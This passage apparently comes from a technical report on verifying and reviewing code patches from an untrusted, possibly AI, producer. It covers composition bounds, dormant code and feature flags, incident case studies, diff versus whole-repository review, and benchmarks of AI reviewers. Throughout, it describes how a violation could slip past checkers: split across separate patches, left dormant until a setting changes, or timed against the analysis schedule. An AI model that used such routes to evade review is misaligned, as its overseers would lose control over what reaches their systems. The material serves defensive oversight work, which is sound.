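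The answer depends on which differences count. An *observer* records certain features of each result, such as the value a program returns, and treats results with the same record as equivalent. The *defect* of a stage is the largest difference that it can produce between the probabilities of its outputs when its two inputs are equivalent. If ε₀ bounds the difference between the original inputs and η₁ to ηₙ bound the defects of the stages, then for any final event A that the observer can detect:

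|Pr(A) before − Pr(A) after| ≤ ε₀ + η₁ + … + ηₙ

With ε₀ = 0.02 and defects of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, the probability of any such event can change by at most 0.08. Two certificates can be joined if they use the same notion of equivalence where they meet, and the joined certificate's defect is the sum of theirs.

This bound limits how much the new system's behavior can differ from the old system's, but it doesn't guarantee safety. If the old system committed a faulty patch in 10% of runs, the new one may do so in up to 18%. Priami therefore treats safety separately. If the system commits only patches that a sound checker accepts, every committed patch satisfies its contract, whatever the model generates. If the checker wrongly accepts a bad patch in at most 0.1% of runs, the guarantee allows an average of one bad commit per thousand runs.

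Neither guarantee covers the interaction between patches. The bound adds up errors across the stages that produce one piece of code, not across the pieces of a codebase. Suppose such a system writes patch 1 and patch 2 under the local contracts from the log-and-upload example. A sound checker correctly accepts both, the probability of violating either contract is zero, and the customer records still leak. The safety guarantee prevents the leak only if each patch's contract requires the merged state to satisfy the policy.

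The evidence for *GenOS* is also limited to proofs, randomised checks of the mathematics, and a small sorting example that involves no language model. In that example, an observer who sees only returned values cannot tell whether a program sorts a copy of a list or overwrites the original, but one who also inspects the original list can. A certificate that covers only returned values is therefore no evidence about overwriting, much as a certificate about memory is no evidence about leaks.

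Measuring a real model's defects could take many samples. For one pair of prompts and five classes of result, Priami's formula requires about 30,000 samples per prompt to estimate the difference to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way later as it does during sampling, which a consumer can't assume if the producer is untrusted. The safety guarantee doesn't need this assumption, because it depends only on the checker and the contract.

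## Dormant code and deferred activation

A whole-state certificate covers the merged state in the configuration the checker examined. *Dormant code* is present in the codebase but cannot run in that configuration, and *activation* is the later change that lets it run. A patch that adds dormant code can comply with every policy about the system's behaviour when it merges and still contribute to a violation years later.

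Dormant code differs from *dead code*, which cannot run under any settings or inputs, for instance because it comes after an unconditional return. A *disabled feature* is dormant code controlled by a switch called a feature flag or toggle. Rarely used code, such as a routine for leap days, is not dormant because it can run in the checked configuration. A proof therefore covers it, although tests may never reach it.

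NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* treats dead and dormant code as "fundamentally the same thing", which is reasonable when the advice is to remove both. Aviation standards separate them. According to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, nothing justifies leaving dead code unaddressed under DO-178C, which governs aircraft software. For deactivated code, the earlier DO-178B calls for a description of how developers ensure that it cannot be enabled in the target computer (Johnson, *Software Development*). Anyone who accepts untrusted patches needs this distinction too, because a feature may be enabled just by changing a setting that nobody reviews.

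### Why a correct checker accepts dormant code

Code that never runs causes no events, so it cannot violate a safety property, and it adds no runs for noninterference to compare.

Suppose the nightly upload in patch 2 depends on a setting. Let e mean that uploads are enabled, and L that the log contains no customer records. The policy then requires

e ⇒ L

If the certificate's precondition includes "e is false", this implication is true whatever the log contains, so an honest producer can prove it even after patch 1 has filled the log with customer records. The certificate is valid, but it doesn't show what the service would do with uploads enabled. If the precondition allows e to be true or false, the producer has to prove the implication for both values. When e is true, the implication reduces to L, which patch 1 makes false, so no proof exists.

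The same lines can therefore be dormant for one certificate and ordinary code for another. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, explain in the forum discussion *Which code is verified?* that the proof covers the C code for one particular combination of options. Every function in that code has a proof, has an explicit assumption in place of one, or is never called. If a patch adds a call to one of the uncalled functions, the proof fails until somebody supplies a proof or an assumption for that function.

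### What can activate it

Suppose the uploader has been merged but does not run, and patch 1 has since added customer records to the log. Five kinds of change could start the uploads.

| What changes | Example | Does a whole-state certificate catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A later patch calls the uploader | Yes, when that patch tries to merge |
| A setting | An administrator enables uploads | Only if the proof covers both values |
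| A dependency | A new version of a scheduling library starts a job that the old version ignored | Only if the upgrade needs a new certificate, or the proof covers every version allowed |
| Input data | A customer's request asks for vendor support | Only if the proof covers every input the service accepts |
| The date | The vendor's contract begins on 1 January | Only if the proof covers every date |

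The patch that calls the uploader may be one line from someone who has never read the uploader's code. A local certificate for that line could well be valid. A whole-state check still rejects the patch, because it covers everything the new call can reach.

Upgrading a library is much like changing code if the service pins an exact version, because someone has to submit the version change and the checker can examine it. If the service downloads the latest version whenever it starts, the library can change without a submission for the checker to examine.

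Settings often reach production faster than code does. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, a company that relays web traffic for other sites, used a kill switch to turn off an internal testing tool. The new setting reached every server within seconds, while a related code change was still going out gradually. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its engineers had used the switch before, but never on a rule of this type. This time it triggered an error that had gone unnoticed for many years in the code that processed the result. For about 25 minutes, the error affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic.

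A data update triggered the 2024 failure of CrowdStrike's security software. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a version released that February defined 21 input fields for one kind of detection rule, but the code supplied only 20 values. The tests and the first rules accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in that field. The software read past the end of the list, and the computers running it crashed. A validation program had checked the new rule, but it also assumed there were 21 values.

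CrowdStrike classes these rules as configuration data, not code, but the difference hardly matters for a certificate. In February, five months before the crash, it would have been impossible to prove memory safety for every rule that the validation program accepts.

A gradual release doesn't catch dormant code, because it tests only the code that runs during the release. Google added a faulty check to its cloud service on 29 May 2025 and released it region by region. According to Google's incident report, which the developer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the faulty path never ran during the release because only a change in policy data could trigger it. That change came on 12 June and spread worldwide within seconds. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) compares the release to placing land mines across the regions.

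### Twenty switches and a million configurations

A proof that covers every allowed combination of settings would address code that is activated by changing a setting, but n on-off settings have 2^n combinations. Twenty settings give 1,048,576, which would take about two years to check at one minute each, and every additional setting doubles the work. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, counted 155 active on-off settings in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 403 in GitLab, a platform for software development. Kubernetes alone therefore has up to 2^155 combinations, or about 5 × 10^46.

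Checking a few likely configurations can miss a violation. Suppose patch 1 logs customer records only if switch r is on, patch 2 uploads the log only if switch u is on, and 18 other switches affect neither. The service complies when all 20 switches are off or when any one of them is on alone. But it leaks customer records whenever r and u are both on, which is a quarter of all configurations, or 262,144.

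A *variability-aware* or *lifted* analysis avoids the list by treating each switch as an unknown. It goes through the shared code and attaches a condition to each fact. Here, the log contains customer records if r is on, and the service uploads the log if u is on. The analysis combines these and reports that the policy fails exactly when

r ∧ u

The calculation does not involve the other 18 switches, because neither fact depends on them. The consumer can then reject the patch or accept it and forbid that combination of settings.

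Researchers developed these methods for families of related products built from common code. *Towards Modal Software Engineering* (2021) introduces the problem with two features that give four products, then notes that the Linux kernel has more than 10,000 features. *Automatic and Efficient Variability-Aware Lifting of Functional Programs* (2020) seeks a general way to convert, or "lift", existing analyses automatically instead of rewriting each one by hand. *Applying Declarative Analysis to Software Product Line Models* (2021) applies a lifted analysis to six vehicle controllers from General Motors.

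The saving in computation depends on the switches having little to do with each other. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the number of features, as Dimovski, Brabrand and Wasowski (2015) point out in *Variability Abstractions*. For example, if each of 20 switches adds a different power of two (1, 2, 4 and so on) to the size of a buffer, the size can take 1,048,576 values, each under a different condition. Dimovski and colleagues derive analyses that reduce the computation by keeping less information about the variants. If the policy requires only that the size is never negative, an analysis can merge all these cases into "zero or more", though like any such approximation, it may reject compliant code.

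A consumer can instead allow only a few configurations and certify each one. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists the combinations of hardware and options that have proofs, and the properties proved for each. For instance, one ARM board has proofs of confidentiality and integrity, while another has only a proof that the kernel meets its specification. seL4 also provides a build option to block any other option that would undermine verification, but according to its documentation, turning this on doesn't by itself give the user a verified kernel.

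The same project is also trying to cover the options. At present, a tool deletes the text of unused options before the prover reads the code, so each configuration looks like a different program. Klein (2025), in *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms*, shows how to replace some of these deletions with "if" statements. The proof then covers both values of the option instead of only the current one, which gives "one proof for both cases", and the compiler still produces the same binary code. Klein counts 1,099,511,627,776 (2^40) possible kernels and says that verifying them looks achievable. This is still a goal, and it would be infeasible if each kernel needed a separate proof.

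### Knight Capital

In 2012, Knight Capital Americas lost more than $460 million because of old code in its order-routing system. The US broker handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares at the time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the incident in detail in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

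The system, called SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's trading platform and sent smaller "child" orders to the market. One of its functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter that tracked how many shares had traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where other code could still call it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. The change left Power Peg unable to stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete, but nobody used the function, so nothing went wrong for another seven years.

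In 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange that would begin on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. Knight began installing the code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

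On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, orders carrying the reused flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares had already traded. SMARS sent millions of orders to the market from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. These led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

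Between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Later, while trying to stop the orders, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This reactivated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

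The SEC faulted Knight for much more than the missed server. Knight had no written procedures for installing code in SMARS and no rule for retesting the router's unused code after changing it. It didn't compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and had no procedure for shutting the router down when it behaved abnormally. One account that collected the unexpected trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight's systems did not enforce it at run time, so exceeding it did not stop further orders. Staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

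A whole-state certificate for the repository might not have prevented the loss. The 2005 change broke only a function that nobody was using, so a certificate for the configuration in use could still have been valid. A certificate for the new code in 2012 could also have been valid, because Power Peg was no longer supposed to be there. But the eighth server still ran the old code and received orders on which the flag had a new meaning. The certificate assumes that the consumer runs the approved state, which was false for one server in eight. Comparing each server's software with the approved version would have exposed the mismatch, and the SEC concluded that a simple second check could have averted the events.

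Knight's failure was an accident. *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, concerns a deliberate case, in which somebody put malicious code into two versions of a compression package for Linux systems.

### Removing dormant code, or checking it before it runs

Knight could not have reactivated Power Peg if it had deleted the code in 2003. Removal is also easy to certify when no allowed configuration or input can run the code. Deleting it leaves the program's possible runs unchanged, so every certificate about those runs still holds, including one for generalised noninterference. Proving that the code cannot run is harder, because no algorithm can decide this for every program. NASA recommends using analysis tools and full test coverage to find such code, and warns developers to check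 that no other project uses it before they delete it. Test coverage can miss dormant code, because a unit test can call a function directly even if nothing in the running service ever does.

Long disuse suggests that code can be removed, but it is weaker evidence than a proof. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes a system that finds flags whose values have not changed for a long time. An AI model then removes the references to each flag, simplifies the conditions that depended on it and deletes the code left unused. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes work on the same task at DoorDash, a delivery company, using several AI agents. Such a system could have removed Power Peg, but it could also mistakenly delete an emergency fallback that had gone unused for years. When the AI is untrusted, its cleanup patch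 also needs a certificate.

Expiry dates at least make someone reconsider a disabled feature. Kubernetes developers can record, next to a switch's definition, the version in which it should disappear. Even so, Tërnava found 603 additions and 448 removals there over about eight and a half years. Half of the switches lasted more than about two years, compared with about six months in GitLab. Some developers advocate a "one-in-one-out" rule, which requires them to remove an old switch before adding another. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) describes developers submitting the patch that removes a switch together with the patch that adds it, while they still remember which code it affects. The removal would need a new certificate when it merges, because the base will have changed by then.

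An expiry date written in a comment is easy to ignore. The consumer could enforce it by refusing further changes to a component until someone removes or renews its expired switches. The date shouldn't change what the running service does, though, because that would be another date-triggered activation.

Settings need the same protection as code. The consumer can treat a change of setting as a submission, and accept it only with a certificate for the complete system under the new values. After their failures, Cloudflare planned to give configuration data the same health checks and staged release as software, and CrowdStrike now tests each new rule before releasing it in stages. These measures rely on tests and gradual releases instead of proofs. A kill switch has to work immediately in an emergency, so the consumer can require a proof that covers both positions of the switch before the feature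 is first enabled. The proof needs to cover the "off" position because turning a feature off can also cause a failure, as it did in Cloudflare's outage.

Rechecking at activation takes less work than proving every configuration in advance, because the checker examines only the one that the consumer is about to use. It also tests the dormant code against its current surroundings. This would have mattered for Power Peg, which worked when Knight stopped using it in 2003 but was broken by 2005. However, rechecking works only if the consumer has a chance to refuse activation. An unusual customer request or a change of date can activate code without giving the consumer that chance, so the proof has to cover those possibilities beforehand. For dates, a proof could cover the period up to a fixed day, and the consumer would need a new certificate before then.

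### Staged releases

Developers have good reasons to keep disabled code. They can merge unfinished work in small pieces, try a feature on a few users, and turn it off if it fails. A ban would push them towards large patches, which are harder to review. Google blamed its 2025 outage partly on the lack of a feature flag, a switch that turns code on or off. According to Slashdot, Google reported that a flag would have let it catch the fault in staging, the trial environment used before release.

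The consumer can keep these benefits without letting an unchecked setting activate code. Operators may use a switch freely if its certificate covers both positions. If the certificate covers only "off", the switch stays locked until the producer supplies a certificate for "on". An unfinished feature can then be merged without proof of what it will do when enabled. The lock has to be outside the producer's control, or a later patch could remove it. A switch locked this way may make the consumer's job easier, because activation becomes a single event that somebody has to request.

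Gradual activation also means that servers run with different settings at the same time. Suppose server A has r on and u off, so it logs customer records but doesn't upload, while server B has u on and r off, so it uploads but doesn't log customer records. If both use the same log on a shared disk, server B uploads the records that server A wrote. A rule that checks each server's settings separately misses this leak because neither server has both switches on. The certificate therefore has to cover the combinations of settings across servers that the release plan allows, including those that exist for only a few minutes. Changing one switch at a time, and finishing on every server before starting the next, keeps the number of combinations small. If r is already on everywhere, the consumer then finds the leak when checking the first step of enabling u.

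## Reviewing the change or re-analysing the whole repository

Few consumers can demand a proof for every merged state, so most depend on human or automatic reviewers, who look for problems without proving that none exist. A review involves two decisions, which people often conflate when they describe the options as checking the diff or checking the whole repository. The *scope* is what the reviewer reads, which may be the changed lines, some nearby files or the complete codebase. The *baseline* is what the reviewer compares the result with, which may be the previous commit (the version just before the patch), the last fully audited state or the policy itself.

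The choice of what to read is largely independent of the choice of baseline. A program can read every file but report only the problems that the previous commit didn't have. A person can read only the lines that have changed since an audit in the spring. A whole-state certificate covers the whole repository and uses the policy as its baseline.

### The log-and-upload patches under each baseline

Suppose reviewers audited the whole service on 1 March and found that it complied with the policy. Patch 1, which writes customer records to the diagnostic log, merges on 5 March. Patch 2, which sends the log to the vendor every night, arrives on 20 March. The table shows what a careful reviewer of patch 2 would find.

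| Scope | Compared with the previous commit | Compared with the state on 1 March | Compared with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | The upload | The upload and the new logging | No answer, because the policy concerns the whole service |
| Whole repository | One new leak | One new leak | Every leak, new or old |

Changing the baseline is enough to show both halves of the leak to a reviewer who reads only changed lines, regardless of the order in which the patches were merged.

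An older baseline also helps when a reviewer makes a mistake. Suppose a tool reports the leak on 20 March, but an engineer dismisses the report and merges patch 2. On 21 March the leak is already in the previous commit, so a tool that reports only problems added since that commit does not report it again. A comparison with 1 March keeps listing the leak until the next audit.

This works only for changes made after the audit. If patch 1 had merged on 20 February, the auditors would have examined a service that kept customer records in its log but did not send them anywhere, and they would have been right to approve it. The diff since the audit would then contain only the upload. To prevent this problem, the auditors could record that their approval depended on the log, which contains customer records, staying on the service's disk. Without such a record, the next reviewer has to read more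 than the diff.

Comparing two versions also leaves out what happened between them. If patch 3 removes the upload on 25 March, a comparison on 31 March shows no leak, even though the vendor has received records on five nights.

Cumulative diffs also get long. If a team merges fifty patches a day and each adds 200 lines, the diff grows by 50,000 lines in a five-day week. Nobody can read that much carefully, so a program has to pick out the changes that matter to the policy, such as all new code that handles customer records and every new way for data to leave the system.

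### How Infer analyses a diff

A wide scope doesn't require rereading everything for each patch. Infer is a static analysis tool, meaning it examines source code without running it. Facebook used it on tens of millions of lines of phone app and server code, and ran it on each diff that an engineer submitted.

One of the errors Infer found was in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The code calls the procedure X509_gmtime_adj to get a time value, and two lines later reads the length of the result. The procedure sometimes returns null, a pointer to nothing, and the program crashes when it tries to read the length. Neither line looks wrong. The null comes from another procedure several calls down, and Infer's full explanation of the error has 61 steps.

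Infer finds such errors by giving each procedure a *summary*, which consists of a precondition and a postcondition that approximate what the procedure does. It works roughly as follows:

1. It analyses a procedure using the summaries of the procedures that it calls, without going through their code again.
2. It stores the result as a new summary. For X509_gmtime_adj, the summary includes null among the possible results.
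3. When it reaches a caller, it checks whether the caller can cope with everything in the summary. The OpenSSL code uses the result without first testing for null, so Infer reports an error.

When a patch arrives, the analyser can reuse its summaries of procedures that the patch can't affect. At Facebook, analysing a diff took about 15 minutes on average, while analysing a whole app could take more than an hour. For several kinds of error, including null pointers and security problems, more than half of the fixes were for errors that crossed procedure boundaries, which a tool that analysed one procedure at a time would have missed.

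O'Hearn (2018) named this approach in *Continuous Reasoning*, which describes formal reasoning that keeps pace with developers as they continuously change a codebase.

As with certificates, a patch can make old results outdated for code it doesn't edit, here by changing a summary that callers rely on. A consumer should therefore check that a tool follows changed summaries up to the callers as well as down to the procedures the new code calls.

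The logger never calls the uploader, so an analysis can connect the two only if their summaries record that the logger writes customer data to the log file and that the uploader sends the file's contents to the vendor.

Infer's developers accepted that it would miss some errors in return for speed and fewer false alarms. By default, it used the previous commit as its baseline and hid warnings that were already there. It recognised old warnings by their error type and the parts of their message that don't depend on location, so that moving a file wouldn't make every warning in it look new. Hiding old warnings helps honest developers, but when the producer is untrusted, the consumer also needs the complete list of warnings from time to time.

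### Reports during review and reports in a batch

Facebook first ran Infer once a night on its entire Android codebase. The Infer team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Developers fixed close to 0% of the reports, although the team believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms. When Facebook then ran the same analysis on each diff and posted the results as comments during review, developers fixed over 70%.

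The developers gave two explanations. First, someone who receives a report about last month's code has to put aside today's problem and remember the old one, whereas during review the code is still fresh in their mind. Second, the right person to handle an old error is hard to find and may have left the company, but an error introduced by a new diff can usually go to whoever wrote the diff.

This result reflects human habits from before AI agents wrote much code, and it may not apply to agents. An agent has no train of thought to interrupt, so a consumer can assign it an old report as easily as a new one. A fix rate also doesn't measure how many errors the tool missed. Timing still matters with an untrusted producer, because the consumer can refuse the patch during review. After the merge, somebody has to find the time to remove the faulty code.

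Facebook also had a tool, Zoncolan, for finding leaks and similar security problems. It traced data from where an outsider could supply it to where it could do damage. The same method could trace customer records from the database to the network if it treated the log as a point the data passed through. Zoncolan could analyse all of Facebook's website code, over 100 million lines, in less than 30 minutes on one 24-core server.

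Facebook's Zoncolan commented directly on the diff when a finding was very likely to be right, sent less certain findings to an on-call security engineer, and left the rest for specialists who searched a list covering the whole codebase. About a third of its problem categories were active for diffs. In one six-month period, the checks on diffs stopped 211 severe problems, and the list for the whole codebase turned up another 122, more than a third of the total.

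### Summaries in ordinary language

Writing an analysis like Infer's takes specialists years. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, tried having language models write and read the summaries instead. Their system, NLForge, looks for memory errors in C and C++. It first identifies which functions call which. A model then describes each function, starting with those that call no others, and NLForge stores the descriptions in a database for use in analysing their callers. A typical description requires that the memory a pointer p refers to has not already been freed. Finally, the model checks each function's code against these descriptions.

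The researchers compared this with giving the model the whole program in one prompt. They used test programs from a verification competition, including the Juliet set of artificial programs with typical flaws. Each table cell gives the whole-program result first and the result with summaries second.

| Model | Juliet: false alarms | Juliet: missed errors | Data structures: false alarms | Data structures: missed errors |
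|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153 → 96 | 0 → 0 | 110 → 206 | 13 → 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 307 → 183 | 4 → 25 | 176 → 177 | 26 → 65 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, compressed | 63 → 137 | 44 → 31 | 42 → 139 | 130 → 57 |

On Juliet, Sonnet's false alarms fell by more than a third and it still missed no errors. But it produced nearly twice as many false alarms on programs with linked lists and similar structures. Over all three models and all three sets of programs, including a small one of more realistic code, missed errors fell from 301 to 216 while false alarms rose from 863 to 948. CPAchecker, a conventional verifier, gave no wrong answers on the same kinds of program, though it left 247 undecided.

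Li and Song call their results preliminary. One sentence of their paper defines a "positive" as a program that satisfies the property, and under that definition the false alarms would be missed errors. In the rest of the discussion, "positive" means an error, and the table uses that meaning.

Li and Song's warning about summaries matters more here than the counts. They note that if a summary omits a condition or overstates what a function guarantees, later steps can amplify the mistake instead of correcting it. Suppose a model summarises the new logger as "writes diagnostic details of a failed request to the local log", which is true but doesn't mention customer records. The model that later checks the uploader reads this summary instead of the code, so it has no basis for flagging the uploader, and neither does anyone who relies on its summary of the uploader.

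A reviewer who relies on a stored summary of a function doesn't reread the code, and so misses another chance to notice what the function does. Anyone who uses stored summaries should occasionally regenerate all of them from the code, preferably with a different model. Whoever produces a patch shouldn't write the summary that reviewers will use to judge it.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public trial of both scopes was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran it to test whether AI systems could find and repair security flaws in real open-source software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the code, records and results of all seven finalists.

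The organisers planted 63 flaws in versions of 24 real projects. Thirty-three were in whole-repository tasks, where a flaw could be anywhere, and 30 were in diff tasks, where the flaw was in the changes made by one pull request. A system scored for finding a flaw only if it supplied an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing. Repairs earned more points. The final lasted about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent about $103,000 in total, and the other teams spent between $8,000 and $75,000.

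Zhang and colleagues later tried to find the same 63 flaws by ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and waits for it to fail. They found 34. The finalists together found 22 of the 29 that fuzzing missed, 15 of them in diff tasks. The researchers attribute this mainly to language models, which could read the change, work out what was wrong with it and construct an input to trigger the flaw. Two teams also had a conventional way of steering a fuzzer towards particular code, but they didn't find any diff flaws with it that the other teams had missed.

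So a diff seems to be a valuable hint, though the figures of 15 and 7 overstate its value. In some of the whole-repository projects, the organisers deliberately chose flaws that fuzzing could find, because they wanted to test repairs. This left fewer difficult flaws for the systems to find in that mode. Several systems also broke down during the competition, so a missed flaw may only mean that the system had stopped working.

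The competition's main limitation for sequences of patches is that every diff flaw lay within a single pull request, so it doesn't show how well AI systems find a flaw whose parts arrive separately. The systems had good reason to concentrate on the changed lines, but doing the same could mislead a reviewer of patch 2, whose changed lines contain only an ordinary upload.

It does show how a complete analysis can fail in practice. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has 4.9 million lines, and its compiled test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space. This probably contributed to the collapse of two systems that had been doing well. Even the winner's system failed on every task for one Java project without reporting an error. A report with no findings may therefore mean that the analysis never ran, and whoever uses the report needs separate evidence that the analysis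 finished.

The results are also dated. Zhang and colleagues mention that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, performed strikingly well at finding and repairing bugs. A system built on current models would probably do better in both modes.

### How much AI reviewers find

A security competition tests for flaws that crash a program or let an attacker in, but reviewers have to notice many other things. For *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) collected 350 pull requests on which human reviewers had left substantial comments, and used those comments as the answer key. He tested eight language models on 100 of the pull requests. Another model judged whether each comment from the tested models identified the same issue as a human comment.

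When given the diff, a short summary of it and basic information about the pull request, the models found between 15% and 31% of the issues that humans had raised, according to the abstract, or 21% to 31% according to the detailed results. Kumar then added material about the surrounding code and finally about the tests. The overall score rewards correct findings and penalises invented ones, and all eight models scored lower with all the extra material than with the diff alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.190 to 0.122, mostly on issues that depend on the surrounding code, where the extra material should have helped most.

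Kumar concludes that models struggle to focus on the changed lines, and advises using the diff alone. That is a lot to conclude from prompts of only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (pieces of words). The average pull request in the collection adds 218 lines and removes 63, which comes to some 2,800 tokens at about ten tokens per line, so many diffs can't have fitted. The extra material was only a few hundred tokens long, far less than a repository. The experiment therefore shows that small additions to a small prompt can do harm, but it doesn't test a reviewer who reads whole files.

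There are other reasons to be cautious about the benchmark. Only one of its 350 pull requests was a security fix, so it provides little evidence about policies like the one on customer records. A single author produced it, and he did not measure how many issues a second human reviewer would find. Several of the models were already old when he tested them. Each model was also instructed to aim for four to six issues, which limits how many it can find in a pull request with many comments.

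*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of what Kumar's test lacks. It has 200 pull requests in ten programming languages and gives the reviewer access to the complete repository. Its list of issues began with 391 from the original human reviews. Six language models then suggested more, and 80 software engineers checked the suggestions, which added another 1,114. Nearly three quarters of the known issues were therefore missing from the original reviews. Human comments are a poor record of what is wrong with a patch, and a model that finds 31% of them may have found other real issues for which it gets no credit.

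The engineers also marked how much of the code a reviewer would need to see to identify each issue. The diff was enough for 754 of the 1,505 issues, 518 needed the rest of the file, and 233 needed other files. A reviewer who sees only the diff could therefore identify only about half of the issues without guessing.

The benchmark tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a reviewer that chooses which files to open. The table compares Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same model reviewing without the surrounding code. Precision is the share of the reviewer's comments that were correct, and recall is the share of known issues that it found.

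| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Diff and description only | 8.7% | 42.9% |
| Agent that reads the repository | 39.9% | 10.1% |

For every 100 known issues, the agent would write about 25 comments and find 10 of the issues. The reviewer without context would find 43 but write nearly 500 comments. Neither is good enough on its own, because a lack of comments from the agent is weak evidence that a patch is harmless, and a team that receives hundreds of wrong comments will soon stop reading them.

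Even on issues that involve other files, the agent that read the repository did worse than the reviewer without context, finding 13.8% of them against 38.6%. It did slightly better on these than on issues visible in the diff, where it found 12.0%, and the researchers suggest that agents focus too much on distant code and miss problems in the diff itself. The differences between categories are small, and the figures are not fully consistent, since the agent's recall in every category was higher than its overall recall of 10.1%.

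Some of the gap may also come from how the researchers built the answer key. The models they tested had helped to write it, so it favours issues that such models tend to notice. Other models did worse as agents than Claude did. GPT-5.2 found 47.1% of the issues without context and 3.0% as an agent, with hardly any gain in precision. Because the results vary so much between models from the same period, they are a poor guide to how agents using later models will perform.

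*AACR-Bench*, like Kumar, found that extra code does not always help. When a text search added the three most similar pieces of code to Claude's prompt, precision and recall both fell. But similarity is an odd way to choose what a reviewer should see, because the code that matters to the uploader is whatever writes to the log, which may look nothing like an uploader. A better search would start from the policy and ask the reviewer to find every place that writes customer data to something the patch reads. Neither benchmark tests such a search.

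For now, it seems sensible to run two separate reviews. One reviewer can examine the diff for faults in the new code. Another can read the repository to answer a narrow question taken from the policy, such as where customer records can go after the patch. The two reviews fail in different ways, so a poor result from one is not a reason to drop the other.

### A schedule for three kinds of check

Wide reviews usually take more resources, so a consumer will want to do them less often. This schedule gives each check a scope and a baseline.

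| When | What it covers | Baseline | Effect on the log-and-upload leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every patch | The diff, with summaries of the code around it | Previous commit | Stops the second patch if the summaries record what the log contains |
| Every night | All changes since the last full analysis | Last audited state | Shows both patches if both merged since then |
| Before each release, or at a fixed interval | The whole repository and its settings, with new summaries | The policy | Finds the leak even if one patch is years old |

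How often the whole repository can be re-analysed depends on the method. Zoncolan could scan a trillion lines a day at Facebook, equivalent to 10,000 passes over a 100-million-line repository, so this kind of analysis can cover the whole repository on every patch. Team Atlanta spent about $1,950 on each of the 53 projects in the AI Cyber Challenge. At that rate, analysing fifty patches a day would cost almost $100,000 daily, but most companies could afford one analysis a week. The consumer should run each analysis as often as its cost allows, rather than assume that every wide-scope analysis has to wait.

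Something that slips past the check on each patch stays in the code until a wider check finds it. Let T be the time between the starts of two full analyses, D the time that one takes, and R the time needed to repair the fault and install the repair. A violation that merges at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the next analysis to start. If that analysis finds it, the exposure is

average: T/2 + D + R

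longest: T + D + R

With one day for the analysis and one for the repair, the figures are:

| Full analysis every | Average exposure | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 16 days | 30 days |
| 7 days | 5.5 days | 9 days |
| 1 day | 2.5 days | 3 days |

Switching from monthly to weekly analyses removes most of the exposure. After that, faster repair helps as much as more frequent analysis, because the total can't fall below two days, however often the analysis runs, unless D or R gets shorter.

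The nightly comparison reduces the average further. Suppose it takes almost no time and finds 60% of the violations that the first check missed. Those last 1.5 days on average, half a day until the comparison and one for the repair. With a full analysis every 28 days, the overall average is

0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 16 = 7.3 days

If the nightly comparison finds 90% of violations, the average exposure is just under 3 days. The longest exposure is 30 days in both cases, because some violations must still wait for the full analysis. The average is more useful for accidental violations. A producer that plans a violation doesn't time it at random, so the consumer should plan for the longest exposure.

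These figures apply to a service that runs each patch soon after it merges. Facebook, for example, released new code to its website several times a day, but released its phone apps weekly. If users receive only versions that have passed the full analysis, a violation that the analysis can find never reaches them. But with weekly analyses that take a day, an honest developer's patch waits 4.5 days on average before anyone can use it.

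The acceptable delay before a full analysis depends on the kind of harm. A patch that slows the service does damage for as long as it runs, so halving that time roughly halves the damage. Customer records can't be recalled once the vendor has them, and the first nightly upload may do most of the harm. Even a daily analysis would come too late for many of those records. The company could let most patches run immediately but hold back any that change where data can go until a full analysis has covered them. The rule would have to cover patch 1, because writing a record to a new file also changes where data can go.

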